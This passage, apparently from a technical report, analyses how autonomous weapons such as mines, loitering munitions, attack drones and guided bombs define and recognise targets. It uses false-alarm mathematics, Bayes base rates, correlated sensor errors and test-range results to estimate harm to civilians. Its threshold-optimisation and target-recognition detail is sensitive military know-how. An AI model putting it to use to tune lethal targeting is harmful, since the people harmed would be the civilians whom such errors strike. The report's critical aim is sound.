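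Some designs are more selective. CAPTOR, a retired US Navy mine, released its torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine but did not respond to surface ships. It could separate the two because their noise comes from different places and sounds different. It couldn't distinguish friendly submarines from hostile ones, so navies had to keep their own submarines away.

Torpedoes have had the same difficulty since the Second World War. Germany's Zaunkönig, introduced in 1943, homed on the propeller noise of escort ships. It could also home on the U-boat that fired it, so crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing. The Allies soon towed noisemakers behind their ships, and these matched the torpedo's target profile better than the ships did. Modern torpedoes also use active sonar, which sends out sound and analyses the echo, and many trail a wire through which the submarine's crew can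 correct them.

Two Russian land mines use similar methods. The PTKM-1R stands on the ground and detects approaching vehicles with acoustic and seismic sensors. It then launches a submunition into the air that scans for the vehicle and fires down at its roof, much as BONUS does. Its promoters describe the targets as tanks and other armoured vehicles. Engine noise and ground vibration can plausibly separate a heavy tracked vehicle from a car, but a tracked excavator is harder to tell apart from a tank.

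The POM-3 is an anti-personnel mine. After it lands, a seismic sensor picks up footsteps, and the mine throws a charge into the air that bursts into fragments. Russian accounts have claimed that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, or friendly troops from enemies. The developers have published no test to support this, and it is hard to see how it would work. The rhythm and force of footsteps might distinguish a person from a dog or a passing lorry. But a farmer carrying firewood walks a lot like a soldier carrying a pack, and a seismic sensor can't detect a uniform. To spare friendly troops, the mine would need something like an IFF reply from a device they carried. Without further evidence, it is safer to assume that the target profile covers anyone walking nearby.

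### Learned recognisers on attack drones

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually send video to a pilot, who steers them into the target. Jamming often breaks the video or control link in the last few hundred metres. Both armies have responded by fitting the drones with small computers that can do two different jobs.

A tracker follows a target the pilot has chosen. The pilot places a box around a vehicle on the screen, and the software looks for the same patch of image in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. The software does not identify what is in the box, so it would follow a haystack as well as a tank. TFL-1, a module sold by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works in roughly this way. After the pilot picks the target, the module guides the drone over roughly the last 500 metres.

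A recogniser detects objects by class. Engineers collect thousands of images, label the tanks, lorries and guns in them, and train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. In use, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each a class and a score. A drone may just show the boxes to its pilot, or it may on its own attack anything that scores above a cut-off.

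In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own, using a commercial Nvidia computing module. The module is good evidence that the drone could run an image-recognition network, but weaker evidence about the target classes, which are in the trained software, and about how often Russian crews let the drone choose. The objects in the training images are the nearest thing to a definition of the target for such drones, but makers seldom publish what they are.

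### Thresholds, libraries and trained networks

The weapons above store their profiles in three main ways, and many combine them. The table compares the pure forms.

| | Hand-written threshold | Stored library | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical example | A mine that needs 150 kg of force | A list of radar pulse patterns | A drone's vehicle recogniser |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the design | Specialists with access to the entries | Nobody can read the rule directly; engineers infer it from tests |
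| Who can change it | Designers, and sometimes the crew | Staff who load new entries | Engineers with new images and time to retrain |
| An object it has never met | Accepts it if the measurements fit | Rejects it unless it resembles an entry | Scores it against the classes it was trained on |

A threshold is easy to inspect, though not necessarily accurate. Before the army lays a mine, anyone who reads that its threshold is 150 kg can work out that a tractor would set it off. The designers of a network may not learn that it accepts tractors as targets until someone shows it one.

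Libraries tend instead to miss real targets. If an enemy introduces a new radar, a strict library has no entry for it and the missile ignores it. Staff can loosen the match, but the missile may then accept civilian radars with similar pulses. The Apache's radio receiver, which detects and identifies enemy radars, has a threat library that the Army can update, and the U.S. Army's *Longbow Hellfire* (2005) lists reprogrammability among the missile's main advantages. Reprogramming makes errors quicker to fix, but it can also change a weapon's target class after its trials without visibly changing the weapon.

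A network can give an unfamiliar object a high score for the wrong class. Suppose a network can answer only "tank", "lorry" or "car". Shown a combine harvester, it gives them raw scores of 2, 0.5 and 0. A common final step, called softmax, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which total 10.04, so the network reports "tank" at about 74%. That figure only compares tank with lorry and car; the actual probability that the harvester is a tank is zero. The shares must add up to 100%, with none set aside for "something else" unless the designers included that answer. Other networks score each class separately and can give every class a low score, though an unfamiliar object may still score high.

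Zhou and colleagues say a good recogniser must cope with new target categories and unfamiliar imaging conditions, often after training on few labelled examples. They also point out that modern networks incorporate older methods, including models of how radar waves scatter off metal. That may help, because the same physics applies to vehicles missing from the training images. A designer can also add a simple, readable rule to a network whose workings are opaque, such as rejecting anything shorter than four metres whatever its score, although the harvester is long enough to pass that test.

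### Searching for a class and holding a lock

How a weapon stores its target definition doesn't determine how autonomous it is. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, recommends judging autonomy function by function, since a missile may navigate by itself while a person selects its target. The ICRC also distinguishes weapons by how their targets are selected. It counts sensor-fuzed munitions and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but doesn't count a weapon merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

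SMArt, BONUS, Harpy and the mines search for any target of a given class, while a drone with only a tracker follows one object it has been locked onto. Brimstone can do either, according to the RAF description reproduced in Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile*. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target through a sight on the aircraft. In indirect mode, neither the targets nor their position is visible from the aircraft at launch, so the missile has to find them. A Hellfire that locks on after launch falls between the two, because the crew has chosen an object but the missile must find it again among others nearby.

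Holding a lock avoids some errors of definition but introduces others. If the pilot mistakes a school bus for an army lorry, the weapon will follow the bus. The weapon can also switch from the right object to the wrong one. If smoke covers a tank for two seconds and a car of similar colour drives past, a tracker that matches patches of image may follow the car instead.

If the weapon loses its target, the software could make it abort, fly on to the last known position, or look for the nearest object of the same class. With the last option, the weapon stops following the target a person chose and searches for any object of that class, possibly over a road that nobody checked.

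## The mathematics of false alarms and changed conditions

Nearly every weapon described so far turns a sensor reading into a number and compares it with a limit. For a mine, the number is a force and the limit is 150 kg. For a drone's recogniser, the number is a score, such as the combine harvester's 74%. Signal detection theory covers both and makes it possible to calculate how much a profile's reliability changes from one place to another.

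### Scores, thresholds and the curve between them

Suppose a weapon gives each object a score and accepts it as a target if the score reaches a threshold. Targets usually score higher than other objects, but the ranges overlap, so a tank with a cold engine may score below a lorry with a hot one. The probability of detection, *d*, is the chance that a real target reaches the threshold, so the weapon misses a share 1 − *d* of real targets. The false alarm probability, *f*, is the chance that a non-target reaches the threshold.

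Lowering the threshold raises both *d* and *f*. Plotting *d* against *f* for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the weapon accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. A better sensor's curve rises more steeply at the start, so the weapon can detect many targets while accepting few other things.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use a simple family of these curves. The three worked at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, and their formula is

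*f* = *d* / [*c* − (*c* − 1)*d*]

The number *c* measures how well the sensor separates targets from non-targets. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of accepting a target, *d*/(1 − *d*), are *c* times the odds of accepting a non-target. At *c* = 1 the two odds are equal, so the sensor can't separate the classes. The paper's examples use *c* = 100.

| Targets accepted (*d*) | Targets missed | Non-targets accepted (*f*) if *c* = 100 | Non-targets accepted (*f*) if *c* = 1 |
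|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

With the good sensor, cutting misses from 20% to 10% roughly doubles the false alarms, and cutting them to 1% makes the weapon accept half of the non-targets it meets. The right-hand column describes two armies that drive the same model of tank. Their tanks produce the same spread of scores, so any threshold accepts both sides' tanks at the same rate. Raising the threshold reduces attacks on both armies by the same proportion, so telling them apart requires a different measurement, such as an IFF reply.

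### One object in two, then one in a hundred

A commander needs to know something that neither *d* nor *f* gives directly, namely what share of the objects the weapon accepts are real targets. Bayes' rule supplies it. Let *b*, the base rate, be the share of targets among all the objects the weapon examines. The chance that an object is a target and the weapon accepts it is *bd*. The chance that it is something else and the weapon accepts it anyway is (1 − *b*)*f*. Those are the only ways to be accepted, so

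P(target, given acceptance) = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

One profile in the table accepts 80% of targets and 3.8% of non-targets. These values are illustrative, and measured values depend heavily on the conditions of the trial. If half of the 1,000 objects in an area are targets, a weapon using this profile accepts 400 of the 500 targets and about 19 of the 500 non-targets, so about 95% of the objects it accepts are targets.

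Suppose the weapon is moved to an area where one object in a hundred is a target. Of 1,000 objects, 10 are targets, and the weapon accepts 8 of them. It also accepts about 38 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 46 accepted objects, or 17%, are targets, although *d* and *f* haven't changed. Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance in Iraq in 2003, with few enemy missiles and very many friendly flights.

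To get back to 95% in the second area, engineers would have to cut the false alarm probability 99-fold, to about one in 2,600, without losing any detections. They would also struggle to prove that they had done it. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) set out the arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than a given value, testers need to run a number of trials equal to about three divided by that value, and observe no failures. Here that means presenting about 7,700 look-alikes to the weapon without one false alarm.

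### A munition with one warhead

Bayes' rule treats each object separately. A munition that flies over an area looking for a target can attack only once, so a false alarm early in the search also costs it any target further on. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, builds this into a model. He scatters look-alikes at random over the search area, where a look-alike is anything with the potential to fool the recognition software, for example because it has a similar size and shape. Then

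α = η*f* and P(no false attack) = e^(−α*A*)

- η is the average number of look-alikes per square kilometre.
- *f* is the chance that the munition attacks a look-alike it encounters.
- α is the false target attack rate, in attacks per square kilometre.
- *A* is the area searched, in square kilometres.
- e is the constant 2.718.

The exponential comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of randomly scattered events. If the munition could attack any number of times, it would make α*A* false attacks on average, and e^(−α*A*) is the chance of making none. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−α*A*). This chance roughly doubles when either the area or the density of look-alikes doubles, as long as it is small. As either grows further, the chance levels off towards 1.

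If one real target also sits somewhere in the area, with every position equally likely, the munition has to reach it before a look-alike uses up the warhead. Averaging over the target's possible positions gives

P(attack on the target) = *d*(1 − e^(−α*A*)) / (α*A*)

Kish and colleagues add the matching formula for the probability of a false attack, 1 − P(attack on the target) − (1 − *d*)e^(−α*A*). The last term is the chance that the munition misses the target and attacks nothing else before its search ends.

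Suppose a munition using the same profile (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.0385) searches 50 square kilometres, the area in one of Jacques's examples, and there is one look-alike for every two square kilometres, so η is 0.5. Then α is 0.0192 and α*A* is 0.96. The munition attacks the real target 51% of the time, a look-alike 41% of the time, and nothing 8% of the time. With ten times as many look-alikes, as there might be around a town, it attacks the target 8% of the time and a look-alike 92% of the time.

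Restricting the search area makes false attacks much less likely. If intelligence narrows the target's position to 5 square kilometres, at the original density, the munition attacks the target 76% of the time and a look-alike 6% of the time. A BONUS submunition searches a circle 200 metres across, or about 0.03 square kilometres. Even at the town's density, the same *f* would give it about a 0.6% chance of a false attack.

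Because η depends on the location, no manufacturer can give a single value of α for a weapon. Jacques expects it to be much lower when the target is a Scud missile launcher in a desert than when it is a command van near a highway junction. He reports that earlier analyses found the false target attack rate to be the most critical factor in whether these munitions succeed.

The model has two weaknesses that matter for civilians. It assumes that look-alikes are scattered independently, but real vehicles cluster on roads and in car parks, so the BONUS figure would be badly wrong for a circle containing a bus depot. It also needs a value for η. Kish and colleagues say planners can get the densities from the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units and equipment. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, likewise relies on "readily available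 battlespace intelligence". But an order of battle doesn't list school buses or tractors, which may be most of the look-alikes. Jacques's fuller version gives each type of non-target its own density and chance of attack, then adds up the products. Analysts could use this version to estimate harm to civilian vehicles if they had counts of those vehicles.

### How costs set the threshold

A stricter threshold can make a munition more likely to attack its target, because the munition is less likely to have used its warhead on a look-alike first. Kish and colleagues work an example with the same curve (*c* = 100) and 25 expected look-alikes, which matches the 50-square-kilometre case above. The chance of attacking the target peaks at 53.5%, when *d* is 0.723. Lowering *d* from 0.8 to 0.723 also reduces false attacks from 41% to 32%.

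Beyond that point, reducing false attacks also reduces effectiveness somewhat. If the planner caps false attacks at 20%, the best *d* drops to 0.563 and the munition attacks its target 48% of the time. The cap lowers effectiveness by five or six percentage points and false attacks by twelve, a trade-off many commanders would probably accept.

In another of their examples, planners know roughly where the target is but let the munition search a radius of ten standard deviations of that estimate. Under the same 20% cap, with a fixed threshold, the munition attacks its target less than 6% of the time. Most of the area it searches holds only look-alikes, so the threshold must be extremely strict. In this case, searching a smaller area helps far more than making the recogniser stricter. By the same formulas, cutting the radius to two standard deviations and setting *d* at 0.7 raises the chance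 of attacking the target to 54%, with false attacks at 19%.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best schedule for a target that could be anywhere ends in what they call a "go for broke" tactic, in which the munition accepts anything it encounters near the end of the search. The calculation gives no value to saving a munition or to sparing a non-target such as a bus. Varying the threshold improves the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4%, and a cap on false attacks makes the threshold vary less.

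A more general method puts a price on each error. Fitch, Oxley and Schubert Kabban, in *Optimal Fusion Rules for Label Fusion of Dependent Classification Systems*, use a measure called Bayes cost, which multiplies the probability of each error by its cost and by how common the true class is, then adds the results. With only targets and non-targets, the average cost per object is

*b*(1 − *d*)*C*ₘ + (1 − *b*)*f* *C*ₓ

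where *C*ₘ is the cost of a miss and *C*ₓ the cost of a false attack. The rule that minimises it is simple. If an object has probability *q* of being a target, rejecting it costs *qC*ₘ on average and accepting it costs (1 − *q*)*C*ₓ. So the weapon should accept the object only when *q* exceeds *C*ₓ/(*C*ₓ + *C*ₘ).

Two weapons could sensibly have nearly opposite thresholds for firing, because the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a navy judges that failing to stop a missile is 99 times as bad as firing at a harmless track, its ship should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. If an army judges that hitting a bus is 49 times as bad as letting a tank go, its munition should attack only when the chance that the target is a tank is above 98%.

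Missile defences have even more reason to fire because they have so little time. A crew that waits for another radar sweep gets better evidence but loses part of its 20 seconds, and perhaps the chance of a second shot. A missile that gets through hits the ship, whereas a tank that escapes may still be there to attack the next day. The Navy's specimen doctrine sets looser criteria for Phalanx for this reason. Those criteria also suit empty sea, where a false track is often a wave or a bird and firing at it wastes only ammunition. Under an air corridor, a false track may be an airliner, so a threshold based on the price of ammunition is far too low.

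Even when each false alarm does little harm, an aircraft that releases flares at every one may have none left for a real missile. Hovland (2006), in *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs*, models an aircraft's chance of survival using the rate of missile attacks, the rate of false alarms, the probability of detecting a missile and the length of the mission.

The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, applied similar reasoning to fratricide in its report on combat identification. Its chart shows that as commanders allow freer firing, the enemy kills fewer friendly troops but their own side kills more. Total casualties are lowest between the strictest and loosest rules, so "minimum casualties is usually not the same as minimum fratricide". Better identification reduces fratricide under any given rules, but the board expected commanders to respond by loosening them,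 so fratricide would fall by less than if the rules stayed the same. The chart counts only friendly casualties. Including civilians would probably move the lowest point towards stricter rules.

### Wrong definitions and changed conditions

These probabilities can also define specification error and distribution shift exactly. Let *x* be the sensor reading from an object. Let *y* be 1 if the object belongs to the intended target set, and let *a*(*x*) be 1 if the profile accepts the reading; both are 0 otherwise. Let P₀ be the probabilities under the conditions the designers planned for, with every sensor working, and let P₁ be the probabilities in actual use.

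A profile has a specification error if P₀(*a*(*x*) ≠ *y*) is greater than zero. Almost every profile has one, so its size and origin matter more than its existence. Some of the error may be avoidable, if the designers could have written a better rule for the same readings. No rule based on those readings can avoid the rest, because targets and non-targets sometimes give the same reading. For any reading *x*, even the best rule is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller of P₀(*y* = 1 | *x*) and P₀(*y* = 0 | *x*). The anti-vehicle mine reacts the same way to an army truck and a school bus, and the mistake there was choosing pressure as the measurement, or laying the mine on a road that both use.

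Distribution shift means that P₁(*x*, *y*) differs from P₀(*x*, *y*). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several forms, three of which matter most here.

In a covariate shift, the mix of sensor readings changes, so P(*x*) changes, but each reading means what it did before, so P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that engineers trained on daytime images and then used at night. A drone's recogniser would face the same problem if engineers had trained it on side views of tanks and then used it on front views. A front view still shows a tank, so a perfect rule would classify it correctly, but a trained network may not, because it learned from very few front views.

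In a label shift, the classes become more or less common, so P(*y*) changes, but each class looks the same as before, so P(*x* | *y*) stays constant. The move from one target in two to one in a hundred was a pure label shift. Because *d* and *f* don't change, a label shift is the easiest kind to correct on paper. The correction only requires putting the new base rate into Bayes' rule, but someone has to know that rate.

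In a concept shift, the same sensor reading becomes more or less likely to come from a target. Suppose a militia uses 80 of the 100 pickup trucks in a valley, then withdraws and leaves the trucks to the residents. The sensor still detects 100 hot engines on the same roads, but the chance that any one truck is a target has fallen from 80% to almost zero.

Hodge and colleagues review software that compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alert when they differ. Such software could plausibly detect the night images and perhaps, over many readings, a change in the mix of vehicles. It can't detect the change in the valley without information from outside the sensor, because by definition the readings there haven't changed.

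Real cases often combine these forms. In the earlier example of sun-heated desert roofs, the sensor detects more hot objects, and each is less likely to be a tank. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as causes of covariate shift. An accident investigator would do better to classify both as input faults, since the remedy is to repair the equipment or the software rather than to retrain the recogniser.

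Responsibility for a failure depends on which conditions the makers said the system could handle. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its declared conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but hardly appears in the training images. Similarly, a commander who takes a weapon somewhere its makers excluded is responsible if it fails there. If the makers declared the weapon fit for deserts but trained it only on northern ranges, they are responsible, even though the two failures may look much the same statistically.

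### Whether more sensors solve the problem

One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second sensor and attack only when both agree. If the sensors' errors are independent, their false alarm probabilities multiply. Two sensors that each accept 3.85% of non-targets would together accept 0.15%, or about one in 680, but they would accept only 64% of targets instead of 80%. In the area where one object in a hundred is a target, the share of accepted objects that are targets would rise from 17% to 81%.

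Testing would also require far fewer look-alikes if the sensors were independent. Showing that a whole weapon has a false alarm probability below one in 2,600 took about 7,700 look-alikes. By the formula in Gottschalk and colleagues, testers could show the same for a weapon with two independent sensors by testing each sensor on fewer than 200 look-alikes and multiplying the results. The same multiplication applies to the layered missile defence described earlier, and the Defense Science Board likewise compared identification to a layered defence in which a wrong firing is a "leaker".

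The result depends on the assumption of independence, which the literature often makes for convenience. *The effects of correlation on the performance of ATR systems* (2009) notes that analysts often assume independence when they combine target recognition systems, although the sensors and classifiers may be correlated. If two sensors have the same false alarm probability *f*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a non-target is

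*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on small academic image sets and tried to make them fail independently. Even when the networks had different designs and separate training data, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough.

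Those were simple image tasks, so 0.60 is not an estimate for any weapon, but it can illustrate the effect of correlated errors. With that correlation, the two sensors would jointly accept 2.4% of non-targets instead of 0.15%. If their errors on real targets were equally correlated, only 24% of accepted objects would be real targets, compared with 17% for one sensor. Fitch and colleagues measure this dependence with a dependency ratio, the true joint probability divided by the joint probability expected if the sensors were independent. For these false acceptances, the ratio is 16. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) shows, for cooperating drones, that two fully dependent sensors both report exactly as often as one does alone, so the second report adds no information.

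Jacques explains how munitions' mistakes can be correlated without any link between their sensors. Suppose 60% of look-alikes have a 5% chance of fooling a munition, 10% have a 10% chance and 30% have a 20% chance, for an average of 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the chance that the next one makes the same mistake about that object rises to 14.5%, because the first mistake is evidence that the object is one of the more confusing ones. Approaching from a different direction can reduce the correlation, but Jacques doesn't expect this to eliminate it.

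The warm bus under a BONUS submunition could be an extreme example. Heat and height are very different physical properties, but both sensors may measure the bus perfectly, and it might still match the target definition on both. In that case there are no independent sensor errors whose probabilities can be multiplied.

Shared causes can also make working sensors fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and compound faults. Designs that combine sensors often assume that each degrades separately, which is false for software, calibration and compound faults. Engineers can model the dependence, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that it is hard to estimate from such rare failures. Better sensors make joint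 failures even rarer, which leaves less data for the estimate.

Requiring agreement can also reduce the chance of destroying the target when the errors are independent. Jacques simulated two munitions that attack only if both identify the object as a target, and assumed independent errors. This rule raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49% when there were many false alarms per square kilometre, but lowered it from 72% to 70% when there were few, because the extra misses outweighed the false attacks avoided.

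American pilots faced the same trade-off in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Defense Science Board, they could fire at another aircraft only if it gave no friendly IFF reply, a sensor positively indicated that it was hostile, and an outside source such as a radar aircraft confirmed this. The Navy's F-18s lacked the equipment to satisfy the rule and could not take part in that fight. The board thought this may have prompted the decision to fit IFF interrogators to 450 of them for more than $200 million.

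## Trials and experiments: accuracy when conditions change

Detection and false alarm probabilities have to come from trials. Armed forces drop or fire complete weapons at vehicles on a test range. These trials are realistic but so expensive that the three American munitions below each had only about 30 to 120 shots in their main operational trials. Researchers who study only the recognition software can test it on thousands of stored images for almost nothing, but these tests leave out the flight, the wind and the crew.

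### Three munitions on the range

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American cluster bomb that spreads 40 small projectiles over a group of vehicles. Each projectile scans the ground with an infrared sensor and fires a metal slug at a heat source such as an engine compartment. GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the early trials, in which the Air Force scored the weapon against a model of an enemy regiment's advance guard, with tanks, armoured personnel carriers, trucks, armoured artillery and command vehicles. Across 27 tests with live warheads, the weapon averaged about 60% more kills per aircraft pass than required, although five tests fell short.

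The count of kills per pass is good evidence that the sensor detects warm military vehicles, but almost no evidence about false attacks. Trucks were among the intended targets, and the count has no penalty for hitting anything else. The weapon's requirement also covered only moving or idling vehicles, whose engines are warm. By May 1991 the Air Force had run ten tests with countermeasures meant to confuse the sensor and altimeter. It had analysed three, and in those the weapon still beat the requirement.

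Most test releases were at low altitude and high speed, where the weapon works best, and a computer model covered greater heights. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) objected that the flight tests had not confirmed multiple kills across the full range of heights. A year later, according to the 1998 entry of DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the Pentagon's test office found the weapon effective only from low altitude. The Air Force was by then developing a new sensor for cooler targets and countermeasures, but that sensor was also having problems. The upgraded weapon met all its requirements in 2002. For a later variant, according to the 2004 entry of DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, the Air Force released a single weapon against the same array of vehicles it had used before. Reusing the array made the comparison fair but did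 not show how the weapon would perform against other vehicles or on other ground.

The US Army's SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) did well in controlled trials and badly in a realistic one. It was an artillery shell with two submunitions that used infrared and millimetre-wave sensors, much like SMArt 155, and its main targets were self-propelled howitzers. GAO's *Sense and Destroy Armor* had already warned that the shell was not ready for production because development tests had not shown the reliability the Army required.

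DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)* describes 1997 tests in Arizona and Alaska, where testers fired at a mixture of real vehicles and simulators in sun, rain and snow. Some of the targets were behind earth banks or under camouflage nets, and the testers placed other armoured vehicles around the main array. A working submunition that arrived over the target could detect and destroy it under these conditions.

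In August 1998 soldiers in Alaska fired 120 rounds at a nearly identical array, this time entirely of real vehicles. SADARM killed too few of them, and the test office judged it "not effective". The soldiers had fired from 19.4 kilometres instead of 15. They had also calculated their aim from the wind near the guns, whereas the 1997 testers had used the wind over the target, which troops in combat would not know. The test office listed poor reliability at long range, the countermeasures and the wind as possible causes.

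Lower reliability alone could explain much of the poor result. Submunitions worked 73% of the time at 15 kilometres but only 44% at 18. If all 240 had come out of their shells, about 175 would have worked at the shorter range and about 106 at the longer one. The target profile may therefore have been no worse in 1998 than in 1997. Because the range, the wind data and the people aiming the guns all changed together, the trial showed that SADARM failed but not how much each change contributed.

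The Small Diameter Bomb II, a 250-pound glide bomb also called StormBreaker, is one of the few weapons with a published classification score. Its radar and infrared seeker makes a coarse distinction between wheeled and tracked vehicles. The 2016 entry of DOT&E's *SDB II* reports that the bomb engaged and classified its target correctly on 15 of 19 test flights. Of the other four flights, one hit the secondary target and three had failures. The 2018 entry reports 19 successes in 22 flights. If those flights are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 65% and 97%.

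In a series of 31 drops completed in May 2018, testers made the conditions harder by jamming GPS, having vehicles stop and start, and adding clutter that included "decoy or confuser targets". Twenty-five drops succeeded. The test office published no separate score for the drops with decoys, which is the number most relevant to the target profile. The bomb also had trouble with stationary vehicles in some conditions, and the fix combined new software with new crew procedures.

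In the operational testing that followed, most of the early failures had little to do with target recognition. Seven of the first 31 bombs did not hit as planned, and investigators had explained five of these by the time of the 2018 entry. Two were hardware faults. In the other three, a planning mistake, wrong encryption keys or corrupted updates left the bomb without good data on its target's location. But DOT&E's *SDB II* for 2019, which covered all 59 drops in the trial, also listed three failures caused by the bomb's algorithms or seeker.

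The test office's full report on those drops is classified, as DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II* notes, but some of the gaps are public. In 2019 the simulation that supplements the flights had radar and infrared data for older small boats but none for modern ones. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* reports that range safety rules still kept testers from using the bomb's full capabilities in 2024, and that a development test that year exposed an anomaly in the bomb's targeting software.

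### Stand-ins for aircraft and missiles

Tests of air defences need flying targets, mostly drones that imitate enemy aircraft and missiles. *Aerial Targets*, a later Defense Science Board report (Delaney and Williams, 2005), counted about 750 target flights a year with ten types of target. American forces then had no way to test Aegis against supersonic anti-ship missiles like those Russia had already deployed. One of these missiles approaches slowly, then splits in two about 20 kilometres from the ship. The front section flies the rest of the way at around three times the speed of sound, which takes about 20 seconds. The ship's computer has to reclassify one slow track as a fast missile and a discarded booster, and no test target behaved like that.

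The only full-sized target was a converted F-4 fighter. Size matters because reflections from different parts of a large aircraft overlap, which changes how a missile homes in the last moments. There was no drone the size of a bomber or transport aircraft, probably because of the cost, and the board found surprisingly few tests against helicopters. The board was concerned with whether missiles would hit and destroy large aircraft, and nobody had proposed using an airliner-sized drone to check that a battery would not fire at it.

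Delaney and Williams advised against copying enemy missiles exactly, because intelligence about them is thin, especially about their jammers, which can decide the outcome. They recommended generic targets with varied signatures, movements and countermeasures. That seems right for testing a target profile too, because a varied set of objects is more likely to include one near the edge of the profile than a single perfect replica is. The Air Force later replaced the F-4 drones with converted F-16s, but in 2017 DOT&E was still concerned about the need for a target resembling a stealthy modern fighter, which the board had also wanted.

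Patriot's trials had a similar gap. DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* reports five Army flight tests, all against missile targets, and Patriot intercepted its targets in three of them. Two years after Patriot batteries had shot down friendly jets over Iraq, DOT&E asked for more simulators that could load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", and for tests during exercises with many different aircraft in the air. Firing at a lone missile over an empty range can test whether Patriot accepts a valid target, but not whether it rejects friendly or civilian aircraft.

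### Radar images of ten vehicles

Much of the published work on recognising vehicles by radar relies on one collection of images, MSTAR, which American defence researchers gathered in the mid-1990s. They flew an imaging radar past parked vehicles and recorded them from all sides. The usual ten classes include the T-72 tank, several armoured carriers, an army truck and a bulldozer. Each image is a small square with one vehicle in the middle. A score on MSTAR therefore measures only classification, because somebody has already found the vehicle in the landscape.

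Researchers test networks under standard or extended conditions. In the standard test, the network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and the test images are taken at 15 degrees. An extended test makes a larger change, such as a 30-degree angle, a different version of the same vehicle model, or fuel drums added to the vehicle. A widely used network that Chen, Wang and colleagues published in 2016 classified 99.1% of images correctly in the standard test and 96.1% at 30 degrees. Its error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.9% to 3.9%.

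A steeper view shortens the radar shadow behind a vehicle, and the shadow's shape helps to identify the vehicle. The steeper view also changes the speckle, a grain that covers every radar image because reflections from many small surfaces within one pixel add up or cancel out. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes each pixel as the true brightness of the ground multiplied by a random factor that averages one. A network that learns the speckle instead of the vehicle will do badly on the next image of the same vehicle, because the speckle will be different.

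Li and colleagues trained a large network to ignore speckle by having it predict contrasts between neighbouring areas of an image instead of the raw pixels. Much of the speckle averages out in these contrasts. With a simple classifier trained on top using only a few labelled examples, the network scored 98.7 on MSTAR and 98.4 on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger vehicle collection. These scores are about three points above the previous best and leave little room for improvement on either collection.

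The conditions in those tests were still quite similar to those in the network's training data, which consisted of 320,000 unlabelled images from 17 collections, including MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR themselves. The tests therefore can't show how the network would do with a new radar over a country it has no images of, though training on so many collections is a sensible way to build a general-purpose network. In MSTAR, each vehicle also tended to stand on its own patch of ground during the flights, and researchers have found that a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground around it. Zhou and colleagues still describe real-world use of radar recognition as challenging and call for fairer and more comprehensive benchmarks.

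### Training on simulated images

An army may have no radar images of an enemy's newest vehicle, so engineers would like to train networks on simulated images instead. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well such networks work on real images. Most of the researchers work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained their networks on 806 simulated images from a collection that pairs real images of ten MSTAR vehicles with careful simulations of the same vehicles at the same angles.

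At first the networks got only 11% to 26% of the real images right, when guessing would have got 10%. Rainey and colleagues then added so much random noise to the training images that they resembled neither the simulations nor real images. Accuracy on real images rose to between 73% and 92%. The noise presumably kept the networks from relying on the background and on fine details that the simulation gets wrong. But the team chose the amount of noise by checking results against real images, and a manufacturer with no images of a new vehicle couldn't tune its network that way.

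They trained 50 networks with this amount of noise, identical except for their random starting values.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest of 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
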